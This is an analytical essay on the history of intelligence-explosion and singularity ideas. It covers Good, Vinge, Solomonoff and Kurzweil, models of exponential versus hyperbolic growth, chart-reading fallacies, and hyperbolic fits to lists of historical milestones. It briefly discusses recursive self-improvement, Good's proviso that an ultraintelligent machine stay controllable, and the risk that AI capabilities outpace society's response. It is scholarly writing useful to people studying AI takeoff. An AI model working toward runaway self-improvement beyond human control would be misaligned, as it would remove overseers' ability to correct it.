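# The intelligence explosion in historical perspective: how longer time scales change the picture of present AI growth

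## What do people mean by an intelligence explosion and a singularity?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence, in which better machines design still better ones. A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that present understanding fails. The two ideas have separate origins and make different claims about the course of history, though many writers treat them as one event. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, use both names for one chain of events leading from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. The difference matters when comparing the present decade of AI progress with the last few centuries or millennia, because a long record of population or output can be evidence about one of these claims but not another.

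### Where the ideas come from

The term "singularity" is older than "intelligence explosion". In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology with his late friend von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing. Ulam wrote that this progress made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of the conversation and does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that the memoir's first draft was "written in haste".

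Ulam and von Neumann would both have known the technical sense of "essential singularity". In complex analysis, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value near such a point, so knowing that the point is near barely helps to predict what the function will do. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant this. He does describe von Neumann's habit of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not happen.

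The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, although others had come close to it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, points to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a good enough machine was put to work on designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched how this might happen. Researchers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. In a footnote, Good defines "explosive" as "far faster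 than has ever occurred before in any science", which is a comparison with the past and does not involve infinity.

The version of the argument usually cited is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the step that Good leaves to the reader. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than humans do, then it can design a machine better than itself. That machine can do the same, and so on. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided, Good adds, that it is docile enough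 to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers omits this condition when he quotes the passage.

Put this way, the argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but it leaves open how large the improvements are and how long each one takes. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gives an example in which each generation gains only half as much as the one before, so the improvements never end but total intelligence never gets past double its starting level. He also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving at it. He observed that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that this had done nothing to improve deep learning. That observation is now dated, because Google's AlphaEvolve system proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying language model,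 as the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), himself a sceptic, notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Walsh's example of shrinking gains still holds, since it depends only on arithmetic.

Chalmers also gives time scales. In his account, human-level AI arrives "before long", meaning within centuries. Machines above the human level follow within decades, and machines far above it within further decades, unless disaster, disinclination or deliberate prevention intervenes. An explosion that took thirty years would look gradual to the people living through it but like a vertical line on a chart of two thousand years.

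A second argument concerns speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what happens once machines join the people who make computers cheaper. Let c be the size of the computer science community, with the human one counted as 1, let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. His two equations are

dc/dt = Rx  and  d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

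The first equation turns money into researchers at the current price. The second makes the rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the number of researchers, and Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4 so that the human community alone doubles x every four years. Together they give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the squared term, a large community grows about four times as fast when its size doubles, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff put that date at 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Spending a hundred times less therefore delays the date by only about seventeen years.

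He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually indicate that the equations break down near the point in question. The weak part was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. They had done so only because new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and expecting undiscovered technologies to continue the trend was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He settled for a scientific community a hundred times as productive. To illustrate this, he listed a century of discoveries, including relativity, aircraft, quantum mechanics, nuclear fission, lasers and computers, and asked the reader to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

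Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the intelligence explosion, first in a 1983 opinion article and then at length in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, described four possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that once such an intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He read von Neumann as describing normal progress, which he thought left out the essential element, superhuman intellect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

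### Three meanings of one word

Vinge uses "singularity" mainly to mean the point beyond which we can't predict the future, where "our old models must be discarded". His 1983 article compared the coming transition to the space-time at the centre of a black hole, and in 1993 he described science fiction writers running into an opaque wall across the future. This is a claim about what we can know, and it implies little about growth rates. A villager in 1700 could not have described the world of 2000 either, yet there was no single moment in those three centuries when prediction failed. Vinge adds that the limit of prediction is now only decades away.

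Some writers use "singularity" to mean growth that literally reaches infinity. Chalmers quotes a short argument for it that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are machines running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers adds a variant in which each generation is also 10% more intelligent, so that speed and intelligence pass every finite level together. He notes that known physics rules this out, but argues that machines could still go very far before they meet a physical limit, since human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near one.

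In its loosest sense, "singularity" means very fast change with consequences that nobody can foresee. Ulam's sentence fits this meaning, and so does Kurzweil's view. Yudkowsky later sorted the schools of thought, placing Kurzweil under "accelerating change", Vinge under "event horizon" and Good under "intelligence explosion". Chalmers reserves "singularity" for Good's mechanism, whether or not it leads to an infinity. That choice is defensible, but the mechanism already had a name, and calling it a singularity has helped to blur the word's other meanings.

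The same evidence can count against one of these meanings and not another. Steady growth at a high rate would be enough for very fast change, but it would refute the claim that growth becomes literally infinite. A slowing economy would count against the view of Kurzweil's school but not against Good's argument, which concerns what happens after an ultraintelligent machine exists.

### The dates

Most of these authors gave dates, so their predictions can be checked. The dates for Yudkowsky's prediction and for Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI come from Chalmers, and Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from Walsh.

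| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | machines bring an explosive development in science | 1978, "for what it is worth" |
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine | more probable than not before 2001 |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | artificial community far beyond the human one | about 2036, if the software is ready |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | between 2005 and 2030 |
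| Yudkowsky, 1996 | singularity | by 2021 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | human-level AI; singularity | by 2030; about 2045 |
| Chalmers, 2010 | human-level AI | probably before 2100, surprising before 2040 |
| Walsh, 2016 | superhuman AI without a runaway | about 2046 to 2056 |

Three of the dates have passed. Two were Good's, and both predictions were wrong. The third was Yudkowsky's 2021, though he had marked his article obsolete long before then. The period Vinge predicted has not ended. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. A golden age of powerful machines would follow, but none of them would ever wake up.

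Since 2025 some heads of AI companies have said that the singularity is beginning or has begun. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who declared in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return, so both men are claiming that the process has become, or is becoming, irreversible. Neither man, in these quotations, gives a measurement that would show it. Klainerman denies that any system has reached this point. He argues that existing systems improve parts of their own machinery under human direction, and that a process that sustains itself without people would be a radically different achievement. His standard is stricter than the loosest sense of the word requires, since research could speed up a great deal while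 people still took part in it.

### The comparison with prophecy

Critics have long seen religion in the idea of a radical change that is always near and will end history as people know it, and its founders did little to discourage them. Good thought that man would probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image". In 1959 he had named Utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes. Vinge imagined a universe full of benevolent gods. He also repeated the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, and gave his range of years to avoid the same vagueness.

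Palladium's recent essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* treats the fear of AI as one in a series that includes the fears of nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources and a ruined climate. It finds no popular belief of this type before the First World War. The closest earlier match is the Christian millenarian movements, whose psychological effects on believers the essay calls remarkably similar. It also notes that the millenarians expected a permanent utopia rather than destruction, and expected it from Christ rather than from technology. Belief in the singularity is closer to millenarianism than the other modern fears are, because many believers in the singularity hope for a utopia.

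None of this settles whether the belief is true. Good's conclusion depends on whether machines can design better machines and how much better each new one is, not on the psychology of believers. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation. The essay also gives the example of some people between the wars who expected the bombing of cities to destroy civilisation. They shared the mood of their time and were right that the bombing would come, but they greatly overestimated its effects.

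Well-placed people have often felt that the great change was near, and their bad record is good evidence for caution when someone asks to be believed because such people feel it now. That record is a reason to doubt testimony and predicted dates, but a much weaker reason to doubt a stated mechanism. It is also skewed for predictions of extinction, because no one would be left to count a correct one.

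### Three kinds of growth

To test the mechanisms against history, we need to specify the kind of growth each implies. Let A be the size of anything that grows, such as population, output or computing power, A₀ its size at the start, and k a positive constant.

In **exponential growth** the increase is proportional to the size:

dA/dt = kA, with the solution A(t) = A₀ exp(kt).

The doubling time is constant at (ln 2)/k, or about 0.69/k. A quantity that grows at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size. It eventually exceeds any finite level but never becomes infinite.

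In **hyperbolic growth** the increase rises faster than in proportion to the size:

dA/dt = kA^(1+e), with e > 0 and the solution A(t) = A₀ / (1 − e·k·A₀^e·t)^(1/e).

Here e measures the extra feedback and is not the base of natural logarithms. It is above zero if, for example, more people have more ideas and those ideas let the population grow faster. The denominator of the solution reaches zero at t = 1/(e·k·A₀^e), where the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, which is half as long for e = 1 and 93% as long for e = 0.1. Even with e = 0.1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, though much later.

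In **logistic growth** there is a ceiling, K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), with the solution A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀) exp(−kt)).

While A is far below the ceiling K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. When A is 1% of K, the growth rate is only 1% below k, a difference too small to detect in most historical data. By the time A reaches half of K, the rate has fallen to k/2. New technologies often follow such a curve. A succession of them, each taking over as the last one levels off, can add up to nearly exponential growth, and Solomonoff described the falling cost of computing this way.

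A made-up population shows how strange the hyperbolic case is. It starts at 100 million people in AD 1 and doubles in 1,000 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million in 1001, 400 million in 1501, 800 million in 1751 and 1.6 billion in 1876. It passes 3.2 billion in 1938, 6.4 billion in 1969 and 12.8 billion in 1985. The doubling times, 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … years, add up to 2,000, so the population doubles infinitely many times before about the year 2000. This is the case e = 1. The population in hundreds of millions is 2,000/(2,000 − t), where t is the number of years since AD 1. With a constant doubling time of 1,000 years, the population would have reached 400 million by about 2000.

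The growth rate in this example is 0.05% a year at the start, 0.2% in 1501, 1% in 1901 and 10% in 1991. People at any of those dates could truthfully have said that growth had never been so fast, but only those in 1991 would have been right to think that the end was close. Steady exponential growth can give a similar impression on an ordinary chart, and the writer Kevin Kelly based an objection to the whole idea on this effect. No real population could follow the formula to the end, but a well-known 1960 forecast fitted a hyperbolic curve to actual population counts and got an end date in 2026.

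Yudkowsky gets four years from the same sum by using two years instead of a thousand. Solomonoff's equation behaves like the case e = 1 once c is large. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but improvement on an ever shorter time scale is hyperbolic. As Walsh complains, many other proponents argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity.

Walsh's second objection is that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how we measure it. If one researcher scores intelligence on a scale where it doubles every year, and another takes the logarithm of that score, the second will report linear progress from the same machines. Population and output mostly avoid this problem because we can count people and goods. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim that it grows exponentially means little until someone specifies the scale.

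### Two opposed uses of the long view

People use centuries of history to argue in opposite directions about AI. Some argue that the present surge is ordinary. Steam, electricity and computers each rose steeply, seemed to people at the time to break with everything before, and then levelled off while the wider economy kept growing at a modest rate. On this view, AI is the latest of these S-shaped curves, and people mistake it for something else because it is still in its steep part.

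The other argument is that steady growth is the exception. If doubling times have fallen over the long run from millennia to centuries to decades, then a few generations of roughly constant growth are a short part of a record whose main feature is acceleration, and further acceleration would continue the pattern. Vinge reasoned this way when he wrote that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and that machines that think faster still would open a similar gap over humans.

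The first argument holds only if earlier surges were comparable in speed and reach to the present one and left the long-run growth rate roughly unchanged. The second holds only if growth sped up as the world got larger, which is the condition e > 0, and if there is a reason for the feedback to return after a period in which it seems to have weakened. In models of AI feedback, the proposed reason is that machines do the work of additional researchers. Fifty years of data are seldom enough to decide between the two arguments, because all three curves can run close together over so short a period.

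## When does steady growth look like an explosion on a chart?

An ordinary chart of exponential growth looks almost flat at first and then climbs steeply near its right-hand edge. Kelly (2006) argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that this climb does not mark a turning point in history, because it appears wherever we stop the curve. He wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the same is true for anyone alive in 1800.) Kelly expected charts drawn in 3006 to look the same. He reposted the essay in 2026 because many people still believed they were living through a singularity.

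Philip Winston illustrated the argument with charts in his post *The Singularity is Always Steep*, and Kelly added them to the essay. The first chart shows a curve of progress that becomes almost vertical thirty years ahead. The next extends the curve by ten years. The point that had looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the edge. Winston extends the curve again, then redraws it on a logarithmic axis, where no point stands out.

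For the same reason, exponential curves have no "knee", or bend after which growth turns explosive. The physicist Theodore Modis makes this point in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). The apparent bend moves to a later date if we extend the vertical axis upward to fit in more growth, and it disappears if we use a logarithmic axis.

### The last tenfold rise

We can work out how sharp the bend will look. Let a quantity double every D years, and let the chart end when the quantity reaches the value A. Then s years before the end its value was

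A × 2^(−s/D).

This equals a tenth of A when 2^(s/D) = 10, which gives

s = D × log₂10 ≈ 3.32 D.

An exponential takes 3.32 doubling times to rise from 10% to 100% of its final value, whatever that value is and whenever the chart ends. On a linear scale, that rise fills nine-tenths of the chart's height. If the chart covers L years and the doubling time is D years, the rise takes up 3.32 D/L of the width, so how sharp the growth looks depends only on the ratio of chart length to doubling time.

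We can date the apparent knee by defining it as the point where the curve on a square chart reaches 45 degrees. For a quantity that doubles every D years, plotted over L years, that point falls D × log₂(0.693 L/D) years before the end of the chart.

| Growth | Length of chart | Starting value as a share of the final one | Width taken up by the rise from 10% to 100% | Apparent knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
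| doubles every 2 years | 10 years | 1/32 | 66% | 3.6 years before the end |
| doubles every 2 years | 50 years | 1 in 34 million | 13% | 8.2 years before the end |
| 1% a year | 2,000 years | 1 in 440 million | 12% | 301 years before the end |

The first two rows describe the same growth. Someone reading the ten-year chart would date the take-off to three or four years ago and might look for an invention that caused it, while someone reading the fifty-year chart would look about five years earlier than that. Neither would find a cause, because the growth rate never changed.

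The last row is a savings account earning 1% interest, which the computer scientist Ed Felten uses as an example of exponential growth in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Its balance doubles about every 70 years. Charted over 2,000 years, it looks slightly more explosive than a technology that doubles every two years charted over fifty. In his next post, Felten says he does not expect such an account to produce a "wealth explosion".

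### What a longer axis does

On a linear chart that ends today, showing a longer period makes the present rise look more sudden, although one might conclude the opposite from Kelly's argument. Extending the chart from ten years to fifty adds four decades, for most of which the curve is barely distinguishable from zero, and squeezes the last tenfold rise from two-thirds of the width to about an eighth. On a chart of 2,000 years, the same rise would take up a third of one per cent of the width and look like a vertical line.

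Kelly's claim that the view is the same from every date holds only if every chart covers the same number of years. If people start their charts where the records begin, the charts cover more years as time passes. When a quantity doubles every two years, a chart of the first ten years shows a moderate curve, while a chart of the first fifty shows a long flat stretch and then a nearly vertical rise. People can therefore grow more convinced of an explosion even though the growth rate has not changed.

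Extending a chart forward makes present growth look flatter. On a square ten-year chart that ends in 2026, a quantity that doubles every two years climbs at 74 degrees in 2026. If we add the next ten years and rescale, that angle drops to 12 degrees. Winston's pictures show this effect. But 2026 looks flat on the longer chart only because the quantity grows 32-fold by 2036, so the flatter curve is no reason to worry less about the growth. We can redraw a chart from 1990 this way because we have the later data, but to redraw today's chart we have to assume that the growth continues.

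A logarithmic axis flattens the curve without requiring a forecast, because steady exponential growth appears as a straight line over any period. But it is hard to know whether ratios or differences matter for the quantity on the chart. Felten observes that the Elo ratings of chess programs, the usual measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. He takes this as a sign that huge increases in input can bring modest increases in ability. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that an Elo rating is itself a logarithm. The same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent rose exponentially, so their progress can be described as either linear or exponential.

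Finally, the present will look like one surge among others if the curve later levels off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the aircraft speed record, which climbed through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. A long chart of the record shows a steep rise followed by a plateau, as in a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve).

An S-curve is hard to recognise in advance. Modis calculates that when an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, with more than sevenfold growth still possible, the matching exponential is only 15% above it. He regards this as about the point where the two can no longer be confused. Real data are noisier than his formula, and people who expect a plateau often announce it too soon. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how forecasters predicted year after year that solar power deployment would level off almost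 immediately, while it kept growing as before. Plateaus in other technologies give some reason to expect one in AI, but the steep part of AI's own curve is not evidence that a plateau is coming.

### Growth with a fixed date

Kelly's argument holds for exponential growth but not for hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity at a definite date. On a linear chart the two are hard to tell apart because both "take off through the roof", as Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* puts it. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth curves upward.

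Another test uses the growth rate instead of a chart. For the simplest hyperbola (e = 1), 1 divided by the current growth rate is the number of years left before the formula reaches infinity. For the made-up population whose doubling times kept halving, this gives 500 years in 1501, 100 in 1901 and 10 in 1991. All three put the date at about 2000, so an observer in the Middle Ages could have calculated it.

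Suppose someone applies this test to a steady exponential with a two-year doubling time. The instantaneous growth rate is always 0.693/2, or about 35% a year, so the predicted date is 2.9 years away, and a decade later it is still 2.9 years away. Kelly's "traveling mirage" comes from reading an exponential as a hyperbola. Repeating the estimate exposes the mistake, because the predicted date moves a year later every year.

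Exponential growth always takes 3.32 doubling times to produce a tenfold rise. In the made-up population, the most recent tenfold rise had taken 900 years as of 1901 but only 90 years as of 1991, so Kelly's claim that every generation sees the same thing would not hold there.

Kelly's argument depends on the growth in the record being exponential, which he assumes. Felten makes the same assumption when he writes that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the post that population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. If Christiano is right, Kelly's argument doesn't apply to a long record of population, at least for the period before the growth rate stopped rising.

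An upward bend on a logarithmic chart does not establish that a quantity will become infinite at a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a quantity whose logarithm itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet it stays finite at every date. Over a few decades of uneven data, such a curve could easily be mistaken for a hyperbola, which does become infinite.

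### Levels that matter

Kurzweil, whose book Kelly had criticized, replied in May 2006 with *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same at every point, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He denied that it had anything to do with infinity. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but it is hard to see what lies beyond.

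Kurzweil also corrected Kelly's claim that exponential growth is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kelly had used a chart of great events drawn that way, and Kurzweil replied that extending the line to the present on such a chart is "utterly invalid". A time axis that places 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago at equal intervals never reaches the present. A straight line represents exponential growth only when the time axis is linear. Even then, Kurzweil added, we may extend the line only if the technologies behind the growth will not run out.

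His main reply was that smooth growth has explosive effects once it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. Both periods look the same on a logarithmic chart, but the later growth changed the lives of people who had never heard of the earlier growth.

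Kelly claims that the singularity is "meaningless" because every point on the curve is like every other. A good answer is that redrawing the chart moves the knee but not the year in which the network reached 80 million nodes. We judge that number large by comparing it with something outside the curve, such as the population of a country.

When growth is exponential, even a large error in estimating a threshold changes the date of crossing it fairly little. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That hundredfold range is only 6.6 doublings, or 13 years if computing power doubles every two years.

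It is much harder to show that crossing the level will have the expected effect. Kurzweil knew that hardware was not enough, and he expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. That time has passed, and today's leading AI systems result far more from training on enormous amounts of data than from any such map of the brain. Felten doubts that growth in computing power itself has such a large effect. Computing power has grown roughly ten-billion-fold, and in his view this has been a big deal without fundamentally changing human existence. People value health more than computing, and each doubling of computing power improves health only a little.

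Modis uses the threshold to argue against Kurzweil. He takes the knee to be the time when growth begins to have a serious impact on society, a definition he calls subjective. For American oil production, transistors on a chip and world population, he places the knee at between 7% and 13% of the eventual ceiling. Growth from that point would be at most about 14-fold, which he does not find alarming. But three cases are few, and the transistor case is close to circular. Modis assumes that transistors have three more doublings to go, which puts them at one-eighth, or 12.5%, of their ceiling.

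Kelly's argument works because the length of a chart is arbitrary, but the horizontal axis also has natural units, such as the length of a working life. Over forty years, a quantity with a two-year doubling time grows a million-fold, while the savings account grows by half. A government that needs five years to pass and enforce a law will find the faster quantity nearly six times as large when the law takes effect. If officials begin when the quantity is at a tenth of some dangerous level, they have 6.6 years before it reaches that level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists among the dangers of self-improving AI that capabilities may outpace society's ability to understand and respond.

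These human time scales explain why some steady growth is too fast for people to manage. They do not by themselves show that the 2020s are special, because with a constant doubling time, a quantity grows by the same factor during a five-year delay in any decade. To show that, we would need evidence that the doubling time has fallen or that an important level is close.

### The view from inside

Kelly argues that people cannot perceive a great transition while they are in it, because only those who have reached the new level can see that it is new. He considers this claim more important than the one about charts. He imagines a caveman who tells his friends that they are talking, but they have no idea what he means. Kelly argues that language and writing changed everything, yet the people who acquired them noticed no break.

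Kelly's examples are a poor match for AI. Language presumably took far longer than a lifetime to develop, so nobody could remember the time before it. Many people who used the internet in 2000 could remember life without it, and they knew that something had changed. How easily people notice a transition they are living through probably depends on how long it lasts compared with a human memory. Kelly's claim would also weaken his own case, because if nobody can notice a transition from within, life feeling normal is no evidence that none is under way.

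Sam Altman puts the same idea more cheerfully in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. With a two-year doubling time, for example, the next ten years add 32 times as much as the last ten did. He expects people to adapt, as wonders become routine and then the minimum people will accept.

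But Altman also claims in the same essay that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. Progress would then become faster than the smooth exponential, and how people adapted to the last ten years would be a poor guide to the next ten.

When Kelly reposted his essay, a reader objected that a phase transition does not depend on the rate of change. Water heated at a steady rate still boils at a definite temperature, and a graph of its temperature shows no bend beforehand. The reader argued that the rules people coordinate by could shift just as abruptly while the underlying quantity grew smoothly. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had confused the intelligence explosion with the phase transition it was supposed to cause, and wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now".

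## Do lists of great events show that history is speeding up?

Kelly based his objection to Kurzweil partly on a chart of great events. To make one, an author lists turning points from, say, the first stars to the internet, measures the gap between each event and the next, and plots the gaps against time. If the gaps shrink regularly, the author can extend the pattern to the date when they would reach zero. The method needs no statistics on population or output, so it can cover billions of years, but the result depends on which events the author picks.

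The American historian Henry Adams tried something similar before the First World War. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls him an overlooked forerunner of singularity thinking, who began in 1904 with the doubling of coal extraction. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, a 1909 essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams divided history into phases of thought and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years led to a Mechanical Phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half years and an Ethereal Phase about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

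But the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. 300 years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years, which moves the end to 1905. Using decades moves it to 1978. Adams did not insist on his formula. He thought physicists should assign the values and try another arrangement if his did not fit the facts.

### Two lists and one curve

Most later work uses the list in Modis (2002), *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. Modis collected 302 dates from thirteen sources, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and a list of his own. He sorted them into time bins that were wider for older dates, choosing the widths so that each bin held one cluster of dates. Each cluster became a "canonical milestone", and the published list has 27, from the Milky Way to the internet and the human genome. Kurzweil used the list for one version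 of his "Countdown to Singularity" chart, which plots the time to the next event against the time before the present. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of 20 upheavals, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. When Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the references behind the two lists, he found no source in common. He then turned the gaps into rates, so that a gap of 50 years becomes 1/50 of an event per year, and fitted a hyperbola to each list. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the two results as

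27 milestones: ρ(t) = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov's list: ρ(t) = 1.886/(2027 − t)

where ρ is the number of events per year and t is the calendar year. The first formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around AD 29.

Korotayev reports that each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation. The fit is less impressive than this figure suggests, because the rates span eight powers of ten. Even if the points typically missed the curve by a factor of 1.5, it would still account for about 99% of the variation. In the list, for example, the next milestone comes 1.6 million years after the first stone tools, while the formula gives 1.1 million years.

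Korotayev had serious doubts about the choice and dating of the events, and began to take the lists seriously only when two very different ones gave nearly the same curve. But only one entry, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both. If the curve recorded real turning points, two careful authors should have found more of the same ones. The similar spacing could also come from how people make lists.

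### What memory would do

Both formulas make each gap between events about half the time remaining until the end date. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber arranged history by the same rule in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2006). He counts back from an end point around 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years, and finds great events where the number of lifetimes is a power of two.

| Lifetimes before the end | Date, if the end is 2040 | Some of his events |
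|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | modern humans spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | writing |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | AD 760 | printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | combustion engines, electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | first spacecraft, commercial computers |
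| 1/2 | 2000 | personal computers, the Web |

He allows each date an error of not much more than 10%. That is about 64 years either way for the entry at 1400, but the events he lists there run from the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century to the Reformation of the sixteenth. Every period has several famous events to choose from, so it is hard to imagine a history that would not have fit the pattern.

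Schmidhuber tells readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963, would like to witness the end point, and may have picked patterns that suit his wishes. He also suggests that people and history books may give the same amount of memory to longer and longer stretches of time as they go further back. Recent events would then always seem to crowd together, which might explain why there have always been prophets predicting that the end is near.

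We can work this suggestion out. Suppose that history moves at an even pace, with one notable event every year, and that people remember a share of events that falls in proportion to 1/age. Let that share be 1.44/a for events a years ago. The number they remember between an older age a₁ and a younger age a₂ is then

1.44 × ln(a₁/a₂),

which comes to one event each time the age halves. A list made in 2000 would have events at about 400, 1200, 1600, 1800, 1900 and 1950. The gap after each event is half its age, so the rate is 2/(2000 − t), which reaches infinity in 2000. A list made in 1800 would have events at about 200, 1000, 1400, 1600, 1700 and 1750, and its rate would reach infinity in 1800. Both lists give a straight line on a log-log chart, although nothing in this history ever sped up. The 2 in the formula, close to the fitted 2.054 and 1.886, depends only on how long a list people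 want.

Modis and Panov made their lists within a few years of 2000, and Korotayev's end dates fall nearly thirty years later. This difference is little evidence against the memory explanation, because only the newest events have much influence on the end date. Moving the end date by 30 years changes the expected gap after the invention of agriculture by 0.3% and the gap after the Renaissance by about 6%. Both changes are far smaller than the usual scatter of the points.

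The end date therefore depends on the method. For Panov's list, Panov calculated 2004, Korotayev 2027, and Bellina and colleagues 2016, give or take three years. For Modis's list, Korotayev calculated 2029, and Bellina and colleagues 2058, give or take 18 years. Part of that difference arises because Modis gave ages in years before 2000, as Korotayev notes, but Bellina and colleagues count the same ages back from 2020, which puts the discovery of DNA's structure around 1970. Counting from 2000 would change their date to about 2038.

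### Drum's line

Kurzweil's version of the chart stopped about thirty years before the present. *The Singularity Is Always Near* recounts how the writer Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and joked that the singularity was happening right then. If each gap between milestones is half the age of the earlier one, about five milestones, each comparable with the Industrial Revolution, should have occurred between thirty years ago and one year ago, and another eight between a year ago and yesterday.

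Kurzweil was right to reject Drum's extension, and he said his charts of events were meant to show only that paradigm shifts had accelerated. But then the charts don't predict a date. He recommends a linear time axis for forecasts, but the milestones don't form a straight line on that axis that he could extend. Korotayev plotted their rate on a logarithmic scale against linear time and found that it curves upward, as a hyperbola does.

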